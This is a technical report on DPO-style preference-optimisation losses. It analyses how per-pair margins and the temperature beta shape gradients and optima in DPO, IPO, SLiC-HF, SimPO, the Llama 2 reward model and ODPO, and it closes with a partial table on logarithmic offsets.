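# Per-pair margins and adaptive temperature in DPO-style preference losses

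## The DPO loss and the two places where a pair can be treated differently

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a response that a human or machine annotator preferred, and one that the annotator rejected. DPO uses an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers had previously used to train models on comparisons.

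In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the comparisons. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting far from where it started. This pipeline needs new samples from the language model at every step, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that it holds in memory at once. DPO needs only the model in training and a frozen copy of its starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, recalls that DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. The original experiments were small, with models of up to about 6 billion parameters.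 On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

DPO applies the same formula, with the same value of its temperature parameter beta, to every preference pair, whether one answer is only slightly better phrased or the rejected answer is abusive. Many later methods vary the formula from pair to pair or from batch to batch, most of them by subtracting a number (a margin) inside the loss or by changing beta. It is easy to misjudge how either change affects training without looking at the loss.

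### From comparisons to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

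Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because only reward differences matter. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. The DPO derivation depends on this freedom to shift rewards.

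The second ingredient is the objective of RLHF. It rewards the model for high-scoring responses and subtracts a penalty, beta times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model (the frozen starting copy). For any reward function, this objective has a known best solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

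Here π* is the optimal model, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the optimal model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more steeply when beta is small. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

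The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is beta times the log-ratio difference, h:

h = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. The product βh is the implicit reward difference. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed label gives the DPO loss for one pair:

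loss = −log σ(βh)

Training averages this loss over the dataset. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so h is zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. An h of 2.3 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown tenfold relative to the reference model. The loss does not measure how high either probability is, so both responses can become less likely while h grows, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

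### Margins and temperatures in the gradient

Giving pair i its own beta and its own margin m yields the general form:

lossᵢ = −log σ(βᵢhᵢ − mᵢ)

Its derivative with respect to h, which determines how hard gradient descent pushes the two responses apart, is

−βᵢ σ(mᵢ − βᵢhᵢ)

The minus sign means that a training step always increases h. Below, "gradient" refers to the rest of the expression, which is the derivative's magnitude.

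With no margin and a shared beta, the loss is standard DPO, which still weights each pair's gradient by σ(−βh). This factor is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, equals one half at the start of training, and falls towards zero as the preferred response's implicit reward pulls ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate. DPO therefore already treats pairs differently according to how far training has separated them, but it has no input for how much better the preferred response was.

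A margin supplies such an input. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) interpret it probabilistically in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. If Gumbel-distributed random noise is added to the two implicit rewards, the Bradley–Terry probability is the chance that the gap between the noisy rewards exceeds zero, and σ(βh − m) is the chance that it exceeds m.

A positive margin makes the gradient fade later as the separation grows. A pair with margin m at separation h gets the same gradient as a pair with no margin at h − m/β. A margin of 1 therefore shifts the gradient curve to the right by 10 units of h when β is 0.1, but by only 2 when β is 0.5. Comparing margins across papers requires knowing the β used with each.

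A margin changes the gradient's size less than the shift might suggest. At the start of training with beta at 0.1, the gradient is 0.050 without a margin and 0.073 with a margin of 1. No margin can more than double the gradient at that point, since σ cannot exceed 1. As the responses separate, the ratio of the two gradients rises towards e^m, which is 2.72 for a margin of 1. A margin of 1 therefore works much like a weight on the pair that rises from about 1.5 to 2.7, and a margin of −1 works like a weight that falls from 0.54 to 0.37.

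Beta is harder to interpret because it enters the gradient twice, once as a multiplier in front and once inside σ, where it makes the gradient fade sooner. A larger beta is usually said to make training more conservative, with good reason. In the KL objective, the optimal h for a given reward gap is that gap divided by beta, so doubling beta halves the departure from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues varied beta from 0.05 to 5 to set how conservative the trained model should be. In the experiments in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a small arithmetic testbed for such algorithms, DPO needed a larger beta to remain stable and limit overfitting.

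During training, however, the multiplier in front matters first:

| h | Gradient with beta 0.1 | Gradient with beta 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 8.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |

A beta of 0.2 gives a larger gradient than a beta of 0.1 until the separation h reaches about 8.8, after which 0.1 gives the larger gradient. The two are equal when 0.2 / (1 + e^(0.2h)) = 0.1 / (1 + e^(0.1h)). Substituting u = e^(0.1h) gives u² − 2u − 1 = 0, so u = 1 + √2 and h = 10 log(1 + √2), or about 8.8. More generally, at any positive h the gradient is largest when beta is roughly 1.28/h, and raising beta further lowers it.

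A separation of 8.8 means that the ratio of the two probabilities has changed by a factor of about 6,700. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, this comes to only 0.044 per token between two responses of 200 tokens each. A long run on long responses may pass 8.8 quickly, while a short run on short ones may end before most pairs reach it. In the second case, the larger beta gives the larger gradient throughout. A larger beta is therefore conservative late in training and at the optimum, but not in the first steps.

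Adam, a common choice of optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so it removes most of beta's early effect on the size of updates when every pair shares one beta. It cannot remove the difference between two pairs in the same batch that have different betas, because beta then changes their weight relative to each other. The early effect therefore matters more for methods that set beta per pair than tuning a single global beta would suggest.

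### Pairs with a single label

Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with one label. For such a pair, the loss −log σ(βh − m) always decreases as h increases and approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite h minimizes it, whatever the values of β and m.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) centred their criticism of DPO on this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal model then gives the other response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty. This can happen even when the true preference is not unanimous. In their example, 80% of people would prefer one response, but a handful of labels can easily all agree. Three labels agree about half the time, and with only one label,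 the data are always unanimous.

They also tested this on a small example with three possible actions. They compared each pair once, so that the results formed a strict ranking, and trained a three-parameter model for 18,000 steps. DPO moved all the probability to the top action at every penalty strength they tried. The example has no prompts and no language model, so it is better evidence for the algebra than for how a large network would behave. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* also supports the algebra, proving that a variant of DPO with an extra KL term has a finite optimum on a single pair, ["unlike DPO"](*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024)).

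The problem is milder in ordinary RLHF, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest this is because developers regularise the reward model. The best reward gap for one-sided labels is infinite there too, but regularisation keeps the learned gap finite. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it loses this incidental protection, although early stopping is a practical substitute. IPO, the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses a squared loss that gives h a finite target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) draws the same contrast between DPO and IPO.

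*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the "target reward margin" as the margin that separates the winning and losing responses. Under the logistic loss, the gradient when βh reaches m is β/2, the same as a pair without a margin receives at the start of training, so the loss still pushes βh higher. Training may also end before a pair reaches m.

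The margin acts through the size of the gradient and when training stops. Suppose a pair effectively stops contributing to training once its gradient falls below 0.01. With β at 0.1, this happens when h reaches about 22 without a margin and about 32 with a margin of 1. With β at 0.2 and no margin, it happens at about 15. The cut-off of 0.01 is arbitrary, and a different one would give different values of h. In an idealised case where plain gradient descent moves h freely, βh grows late in training roughly as m + log(β²t), where t is the amount of training. A margin of 1 then has the same late effect as training 2.7 times as long. Real pairs share parameters with thousands of others, so this figure is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

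### Pairs with disagreeing labels

The DPO loss has a finite optimum when the same pair has labels in both directions. The calculation below is original to this report and starts from the version of the loss in which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the single label with the share of people who prefer each response.

Let 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and let z stand for βh, measured as A minus B. A margin m goes to whichever response the label names as the winner. The average loss is

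−0.7 log σ(z − m) − 0.3 log σ(−z − m)

and its derivative is zero when

0.7 σ(m − z) = 0.3 σ(m + z)

Without a margin, this reduces to e^z = 7/3, so z is 0.85. That is the Bradley–Terry answer: σ(0.85) is 70%, and the implicit reward reproduces the share of votes. With a margin, writing u for e^z turns the condition into

0.3u² − 0.4e^m u − 0.7 = 0

For m = 1, the positive solution is u = 4.18, which gives z = 1.43, so the margin raises the optimal implicit reward difference by 0.58. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this z corresponds to 81% support for A, so the trained model overstates the majority. With a margin on the winner, σ(z − m) and σ(−z − m) no longer add up to one, so the loss is no longer the likelihood of the label, and fitting it does not recover the share of votes.

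The result depends on which response the margin favors. If an outside score always places A above B by 1, labels that prefer A carry a margin of 1 and labels that prefer B carry a margin of −1. The optimum then moves by the full 1, to 1.85.

| Share preferring A | Optimal βh, no margin | Margin of 1 on the labelled winner | Margin of 1 for A, −1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.85 |
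| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| 100% | none | none | none |

On an evenly split pair, a margin that follows the label has no effect on the optimum, while a margin from an outside score determines it entirely. The table lists values of βh, which don't depend on beta. The value of h does, as the textbook account predicts. For example, the 0.85 in the second row corresponds to an h of 8.5 when beta is 0.1 and 4.2 when beta is 0.2.

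Splits like these are realistic. In a comparison of DPO summaries with PPO summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that human raters agreed 65% of the time. When one side was a much weaker PPO setting, agreement rose to 87%. If raters judge independently and all pairs split alike, those rates correspond to splits of about 77 to 23 and 93 to 7. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noisy preference data, cites many studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous labels between 20% and 40%. Few datasets record several votes per pair, but similar pairs with opposite labels may have a comparable effect, since the model cannot easily widen the margin on one pair without affecting the other. The algebra does not show how far this restores a finite optimum in a large network, so that has to be tested empirically.

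### Meanings of preference strength

Any rule for setting m or beta needs some measure of preference strength. The literature uses that term for at least three quantities: the quality gap (how much better one response is than the other), annotator agreement (the share of people who would choose the preferred response), and a model's confidence in the ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the difference in quality between two responses determines how often annotators prefer the better one, so a reward gap of 0.85 is equivalent to a 70% share of votes. Amini and colleagues object that the model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent, and the two don't always match. Nearly everyone will prefer a summary to the same summary with a typo, so agreement is high even though the difference in quality is trivial. Two answers to a divisive political question may split annotators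 evenly even though each annotator feels strongly, because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the vote.

Low agreement can also have different causes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over people, so a probability of 70% reflects differences of taste. *RE-PO*, a method for training on unreliable labels, instead addresses disagreement caused by annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and careless or adversarial feedback. The DPO loss handles minority views and mistakes identically, although a model should ignore mistakes and perhaps reflect minority views.

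Some developers ask annotators to grade the quality gap between two responses directly. When developers instead train a reward model on binary labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, the difference between its scores is the predicted log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. This difference estimates how much annotators agree, so using it to measure the quality gap assumes that stronger agreement means a larger gap.

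The model being trained can also provide a measure of confidence, βh, with no extra computation. At the first step, though, βh is zero for every pair, so it can't distinguish between them. Later, a small value may mean that the two responses are close in quality, that the label is wrong, or that training has made little progress on a hard but clear-cut pair. A larger gradient would help with the hard pair but do harm if the label is wrong.

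## Fixed target margins: hinge losses, IPO and SimPO

SLiC-HF, IPO and SimPO give every pair of responses the same target margin, so they don't need to measure preference strength. They differ in what happens once a pair exceeds the target. SLiC-HF's hinge loss stops widening the margin, IPO's squared loss narrows it back toward the target, and SimPO keeps widening it with a shrinking gradient.

### The hinge loss in SLiC-HF

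Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had the same aim as the developers of DPO, which appeared in the same month: to learn from human comparisons without PPO. Their loss for one pair is

loss = max(0, δ − g) − λ log π(y_ref | x), where g = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

Here g is the raw difference between the two log-probabilities under the model being trained, without a reference model. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on a target response, y_ref, which comes either from the original fine-tuning data or from the model's own best-ranked samples. This term keeps the model near its starting point without requiring a second copy in memory.

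The gradient of the hinge with respect to the gap g has magnitude 1 while g is below δ and 0 once g is above it. A pair 50 units short of the target therefore has the same gradient magnitude as a pair one unit short, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks gradually as g grows. If a pair passes the target and training on other pairs later brings its gap back below δ, its gradient returns to magnitude 1. The hinge loss is zero for any gap of δ or more, so a pair with a single label has a finite optimum, which it lacks under DPO.

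Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1.0, so the preferred response has to become only 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model. Training on existing human comparisons raised the model's win rate against human-written summaries from 45% to 83%, as judged by a separately trained ranking model. The win rate reached 86% when the ranking model also labelled pairs of the model's own samples for training, but it was then judging a model trained on its labels. In a more independent test, human raters chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time in a four-way comparison on 100 posts. These results support the recipe as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the margin, because δ stayed at 1.0 throughout.

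Many users will meet the hinge in a different form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version in TRL, an open-source training library, which applies the hinge to DPO's implicit reward difference:

loss = max(0, δ − βh)

With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, the gradient in this version has a constant magnitude of 0.1 until h reaches 10, then drops to zero. Because h is measured relative to the reference model, every pair starts at h = 0 in the TRL version, even one that the starting model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The original hinge gives such a pair no gradient. Winata and colleagues note that δ can also depend on the prompt, through a difference in scores or ranks.

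### IPO's squared loss

IPO (identity preference optimisation) was a response to the criticism of DPO described above, that its KL penalty becomes ineffective when labels are unanimous or nearly so. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the quantity DPO maximises. Let q be the probability that people prefer the model's response to an alternative. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise the average log-odds, log[q / (1 − q)], minus the KL penalty. On this scale, raising q from 99% to 99.3% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

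Their remedy was to maximise q itself, which explains the word "identity" in the name. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains, while the preferences that IPO maximises are bounded. The new objective has a known best solution, as the RLHF objective does:

h = [q(y) − q(y′)] / β

Here q(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn at random from the source of the training data. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so h cannot exceed 1/β. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for the penalty coefficient that appears here as β.)

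To train on individual labels, they use each pair twice. In the order winner–loser, the loss compares h with 1/β; in the reverse order, it compares h with 0. The average of the two squared errors equals, up to a constant,

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The published version multiplies this by β, which changes the size of the gradient but not the target. Without that factor, the push towards a wider separation is 2(1/(2β) − h). With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and the push falls linearly from 10 at the start of training (h = 0) to zero at h = 5 and −10 at h = 10. When the push is negative, a training step makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one. IPO gives a pair at h = 10 the same loss as a pair on which training has had no effect, even if the label is right and the rejected answer is terrible.

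Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which people always prefer the first of two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100% whatever the value of β. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1. In the three-action experiment described earlier, IPO likewise stayed near the reference model under a strong penalty.

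IPO's target margin is the same for every pair only when each pair has a single label. If a share p of annotators prefers response A, the squared loss averaged over their labels is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares this with DPO at β = 0.1.

| Share preferring A | Optimal h, DPO | Optimal h, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 |
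| 100% | none | 5 |

In the earlier example, where a handful of labels makes an 80% preference look unanimous, the error moves IPO's optimal separation from 3 to 5 and DPO's from 13.9 to infinity. The table also shows that the same β has different effects in the two methods. Near an even split, IPO's optimal separation is about a quarter of DPO's, so a developer who keeps DPO's β when switching to IPO gets a much more cautious model.

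*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the squared loss, like DPO's loss, controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far either one moves from the reference model.

The target can also be too small to correct the ranking. Because h measures change from the reference model, IPO's target is a fixed improvement over that model's log-probability margin, whatever that margin is. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, the trained model still favours it when the pair's IPO loss is zero. With a target of 5 and an initial deficit of 8, the rejected response ends up about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

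### SimPO's per-token margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted the reward in training to match what governs generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability per token. In a model that they trained with DPO, almost half of the training pairs with correctly ordered implicit rewards had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response. SimPO therefore drops the reference model and uses the average itself:

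loss = −log σ(βa − γ), where a = log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − log π(y_l | x) / |y_l|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive constant. The loss averages log-probabilities because their sum falls with every extra token. When the preferred response is the longer one, a loss on the sum has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response higher. The original SLiC-HF hinge uses the sum, and when Zhao and colleagues trained on existing human comparisons, summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. They suspected this happened because other models had written the summaries in those comparisons, but summing may also have contributed.

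The gradient with respect to a is βσ(γ − βa). It has the same form as the gradient of DPO with a margin, so it does not vanish at the target. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the target is a gap of 0.5 per token. The gradient is 1.46 when the averages are equal, 1.00 at the target, 0.54 at twice the target and 0.04 at five times the target. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper on confident hallucinations, describes SimPO as pushing until the gap reaches γ/β, but the gradient there is still half its maximum. The paper's broader concern still holds, since SimPO keeps pushing after the preferred response has become more likely, whether or not that response is factually right.

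In SimPO, β only scales the per-token gap, because there is no KL penalty for it to control. A target margin of γ therefore corresponds to a per-token gap of γ/β. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model from drifting, and they acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

They recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own settings varied more:

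| Training setup | β | γ | Target gap per token (γ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

In the Base setups, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on conversations and then trained it on a public set of preference pairs. In the Instruct setups, they started from a finished chat model and built the pairs from its responses. The best target differs almost sevenfold between the two Mistral setups, and both Mistral values of γ lie outside the recommended range. A developer with a new model or dataset would have to search for γ again.

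### What changing γ does

To isolate the effect of the margin, Meng and colleagues set γ to zero and kept the length normalisation. They measured the result mainly by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% in the Mistral-Base setup and from 32.1% to 30.9% in Mistral-Instruct. The second drop is smaller than the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points for SimPO's uncorrected win rate. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries, the win rate also fell more in Mistral-Base (from 16.6% to 11.7%) than in Mistral-Instruct (from 21.0% to 20.5%).

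DPO scored 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2 in Mistral-Base and 26.8% in Mistral-Instruct. The margin thus accounts for most of SimPO's lead over DPO in Mistral-Base but little of it in Mistral-Instruct. Removing length normalisation lowered SimPO's win rates more than removing the margin did, to 11.9% and 19.1% respectively.

Meng and colleagues also varied γ from 0 to 2.4. Reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, rose only slightly with γ, staying between roughly 71% and 74%. The win rate rose at first and then fell. Larger margins spread out the reward differences and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses, which they say can eventually lead to degeneration. They suggest a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, and leave studying it to future work.

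The gradient offers another possible explanation. Without a margin, a misranked pair with βa at −1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a correctly ranked pair with βa at 1. With γ at 1.6, it gets only 1.4 times the weight, and the two weights approach equality as γ grows further. A large constant margin therefore removes the extra weight that the logistic loss gives to pairs the model has not yet learned to rank well. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could degenerate without that weighting, so a very large γ may also cause degeneration.

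The benefit of a fixed margin did not transfer to DPO. When Meng and colleagues added a constant γ to the DPO loss, the win rate rose only from 15.1% to 15.2% in Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% in Mistral-Instruct. They suggest that DPO gains nothing because the reference model's probabilities already act as a margin that differs from pair to pair.

### A narrow and an obvious preference

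This example uses two pairs, each with one label and 100-token responses. In the narrow pair, the preferred answer is slightly better phrased, and the starting model finds both answers equally likely. In the obvious pair, the rejected answer is abusive, and the starting model already gives the polite answer a log-probability 20 units higher. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes towards a wider separation at three stages of training, using the original hinge with δ = 1, IPO with β = 0.1, and SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1. Values can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the losses have different scales.

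| Separation added by training (h) | Pair | Hinge | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Narrow | 1 | 10 | 1.46 |
| 0 | Obvious | 0 | 10 | 1.29 |
| 8 | Narrow | 0 | −6 | 1.40 |
| 8 | Obvious | 0 | −6 | 1.22 |
| 60 | Narrow | 0 | −110 | 0.90 |
| 60 | Obvious | 0 | −110 | 0.71 |

The hinge loss trains only on the narrow pair, because the obvious pair clears the target before training begins. IPO pushes both pairs equally at every stage, and by the time h reaches 8 it is pushing to narrow both gaps. SimPO widens both gaps throughout, the narrow pair's slightly more. Its target of 0.5 per token corresponds to a total gap of 50. Both pairs have passed that target in the last two rows, but they still receive more than half of their initial push.

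These differences all come from the starting model's probabilities, not from how much better the preferred answer is. Suppose instead that the starting model favours the abusive answer by 20 units. The hinge then pushes at full strength until the gap has moved by 21 units, and SimPO's initial push rises to 1.60. IPO's push is still 10, and the abusive answer is still 15 units ahead when IPO reaches its target.

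### Comparisons with DPO

Meng and colleagues tuned and trained all these methods in the same setups. DPO, which has no target, had a higher length-controlled win rate than both SLiC-HF and IPO in all four original setups. In Llama-3-Instruct, for example, SLiC-HF scored 26.9%, IPO 35.6%, DPO 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%. After a stronger reward model relabelled the pairs, IPO came within 1.4 points of DPO's length-controlled win rate and scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, 36.6% to 35.2%. A finite optimum is evidently not enough to beat DPO on chat benchmarks. However, Meng and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which limits how far DPO can separate any pair, so the unbounded separation that IPO prevents may hardly have begun.

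Results on grade-school mathematics problems do not clearly favour losses that stop at a target either. In Llama-3-Instruct, the two losses that do so reduced accuracy least: it fell from 68.7% to 66.6% after SLiC-HF and 58.2% after IPO, compared with 50.7% after SimPO and 49.8% after DPO. But in Llama-3-Base, IPO did the most harm of the four, reducing accuracy from 46.3% to 22.7%, while SLiC-HF raised it slightly. Meng and colleagues observe that objectives with a supervised term tend to preserve mathematical ability, so SLiC-HF's supervised term is a likelier explanation for its results than its hinge.

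### When a uniform target is reasonable

Using a uniform target assumes that every label justifies the same separation, but whether two separations are the same depends on whether they are measured per response or per token. IPO's target of 5 applies to the whole response, which is 0.25 per token for two responses of 20 tokens and 0.01 per token for two of 500. SimPO's target of 0.5 per token is a total of 10 for the short pair and 250 for the long one. The same pair of answers can therefore have a modest target under one method and a demanding one under the other because of length alone.

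Using the same target for every pair is easiest to defend when the data contain only binary labels, since per-pair targets would need a second source of information that may itself be wrong. It is also easier to defend when the pairs have similar quality gaps. For the Instruct setups, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which should remove many near-ties, although five similar samples would still produce a pair with a small gap. When similar pairs receive opposite labels, the fixed target is less of a problem for IPO, because its optimal margin shrinks as annotators disagree more. Opposite labels help less with SimPO, which always applies γ in favour of the labelled winner and so exaggerates the majority preference, as in the earlier calculation with a 70% share of votes.

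A uniform target works worst when a dataset mixes trivial differences with serious ones. A target large enough for the serious pairs makes the model reshape its probabilities over phrasing, while one small enough for the trivial pairs is too small when the rejected answer is harmful. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives some evidence that this hurts performance. Letting SimPO's margin vary from pair to pair raised a Qwen2.5 model's length-controlled win rate from 34.1% to 39.0%, though its win rate without length control rose by only one point.

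## Offsets scaled by how much better a response was judged

A loss can require a larger margin when the rejected response is harmful than when it is clumsily worded only if the data distinguish the two cases. Some preference datasets do, because annotators graded how strong each preference was or a classifier scored each response. Developers at Meta used such grades to set margins for a reward model in 2023, and DPO with an offset (ODPO) applied the idea to DPO the following year.

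### Graded margins in the Llama 2 reward model

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, asked annotators to pick the better of two responses and then to rate their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). They trained a reward model with the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

where m depends only on the rating. They tried two sets of margins and measured how often the helpfulness reward model ranked held-out pairs as the annotators had.

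| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | – | – | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Adding a margin raises overall accuracy by at most half a point. The gain is largest on the most distinct pairs, and the large margin slightly lowers accuracy on the pairs closest to a tie. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set has at most 14,000 pairs and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The error on the difference between two models is somewhat smaller because both ranked the same pairs, but a gain of 0.5 points is still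 only suggestive.

In the column without a margin, accuracy falls from 79% to 55% as the rated quality gap shrinks, and Touvron and colleagues report that annotators also agree less on similar responses. In this dataset, then, annotators agree more when the quality gap is larger, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The margin also made the reward model's scores more extreme and split them into two clusters, and the larger margin widened the split. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift. In DPO, the same spreading would appear directly as changes in the language model's probabilities.

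Over successive batches, the share of pairs in which one response was judged only negligibly better rose sharply, because the improving chat model produced responses that were harder to tell apart. Those pairs have a margin of zero, so the margin affected a shrinking share of the new data. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling".

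### From graded margins to ODPO

Amini and colleagues subtract a similar margin, which they call an offset, from DPO's implicit reward difference:

loss = −log σ(βh − Δ), with Δ = α · f(s_w − s_l)

Here s_w and s_l are external scores for the preferred and rejected responses, f is an increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. Setting α to zero gives DPO. The scores can come from a classifier or human quality ratings, or annotators can estimate the gap directly. Once the scores exist, training with ODPO takes no more compute than training with DPO. Other methods don't need scores because they compute a margin from the model's own probabilities.

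The Gumbel-noise interpretation given earlier follows from a property of that distribution. The difference between two implicit rewards with independent Gumbel noise follows a logistic distribution, whose centre is βh. The chance that this noisy difference exceeds the offset is therefore

1 − σ(Δ − βh) = σ(βh − Δ)

and the negative logarithm of this chance is the ODPO loss. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an offset of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation.

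This derivation treats the offset Δ as a minimum for the noisy difference, so ODPO keeps increasing βh even after it exceeds Δ. If Δ were instead a measurement of that difference, the likelihood would be the logistic density at Δ, which peaks when βh equals Δ. Training on that likelihood would reduce βh for any pair where it exceeded Δ, much as IPO does.

Amini and colleagues also connect ODPO to softmax-margin, a loss that Gimpel and Smith introduced in 2010. Softmax-margin adds the cost of a wrong answer to that answer's score before converting scores to probabilities, so that training works harder to suppress costly mistakes. For two responses with rewards r_w and r_l and a cost c, the probability of the right one becomes

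e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l + c)) = σ(r_w − r_l − c)

This is the ODPO formula with c as the offset. But costs cannot be negative, so the two losses are the same only when no offset is negative. Many of the offsets in the ODPO experiments are negative.

### What a logarithmic offset does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set f to the natural logarithm and α to 1. Writing d for the score gap and z for βh, the loss simplifies to

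loss = −log σ(z − log d) = log(1 + d·e^(−z))

Setting d to 1 in this expression gives DPO's loss. The expression's gradient with respect to z has magnitude d / (d + e^z), which is d / (1 + d) at the start of training, when z is zero.

| Score gap d | Offset log d | Gradient factor at z = 0 | Gradient factor at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
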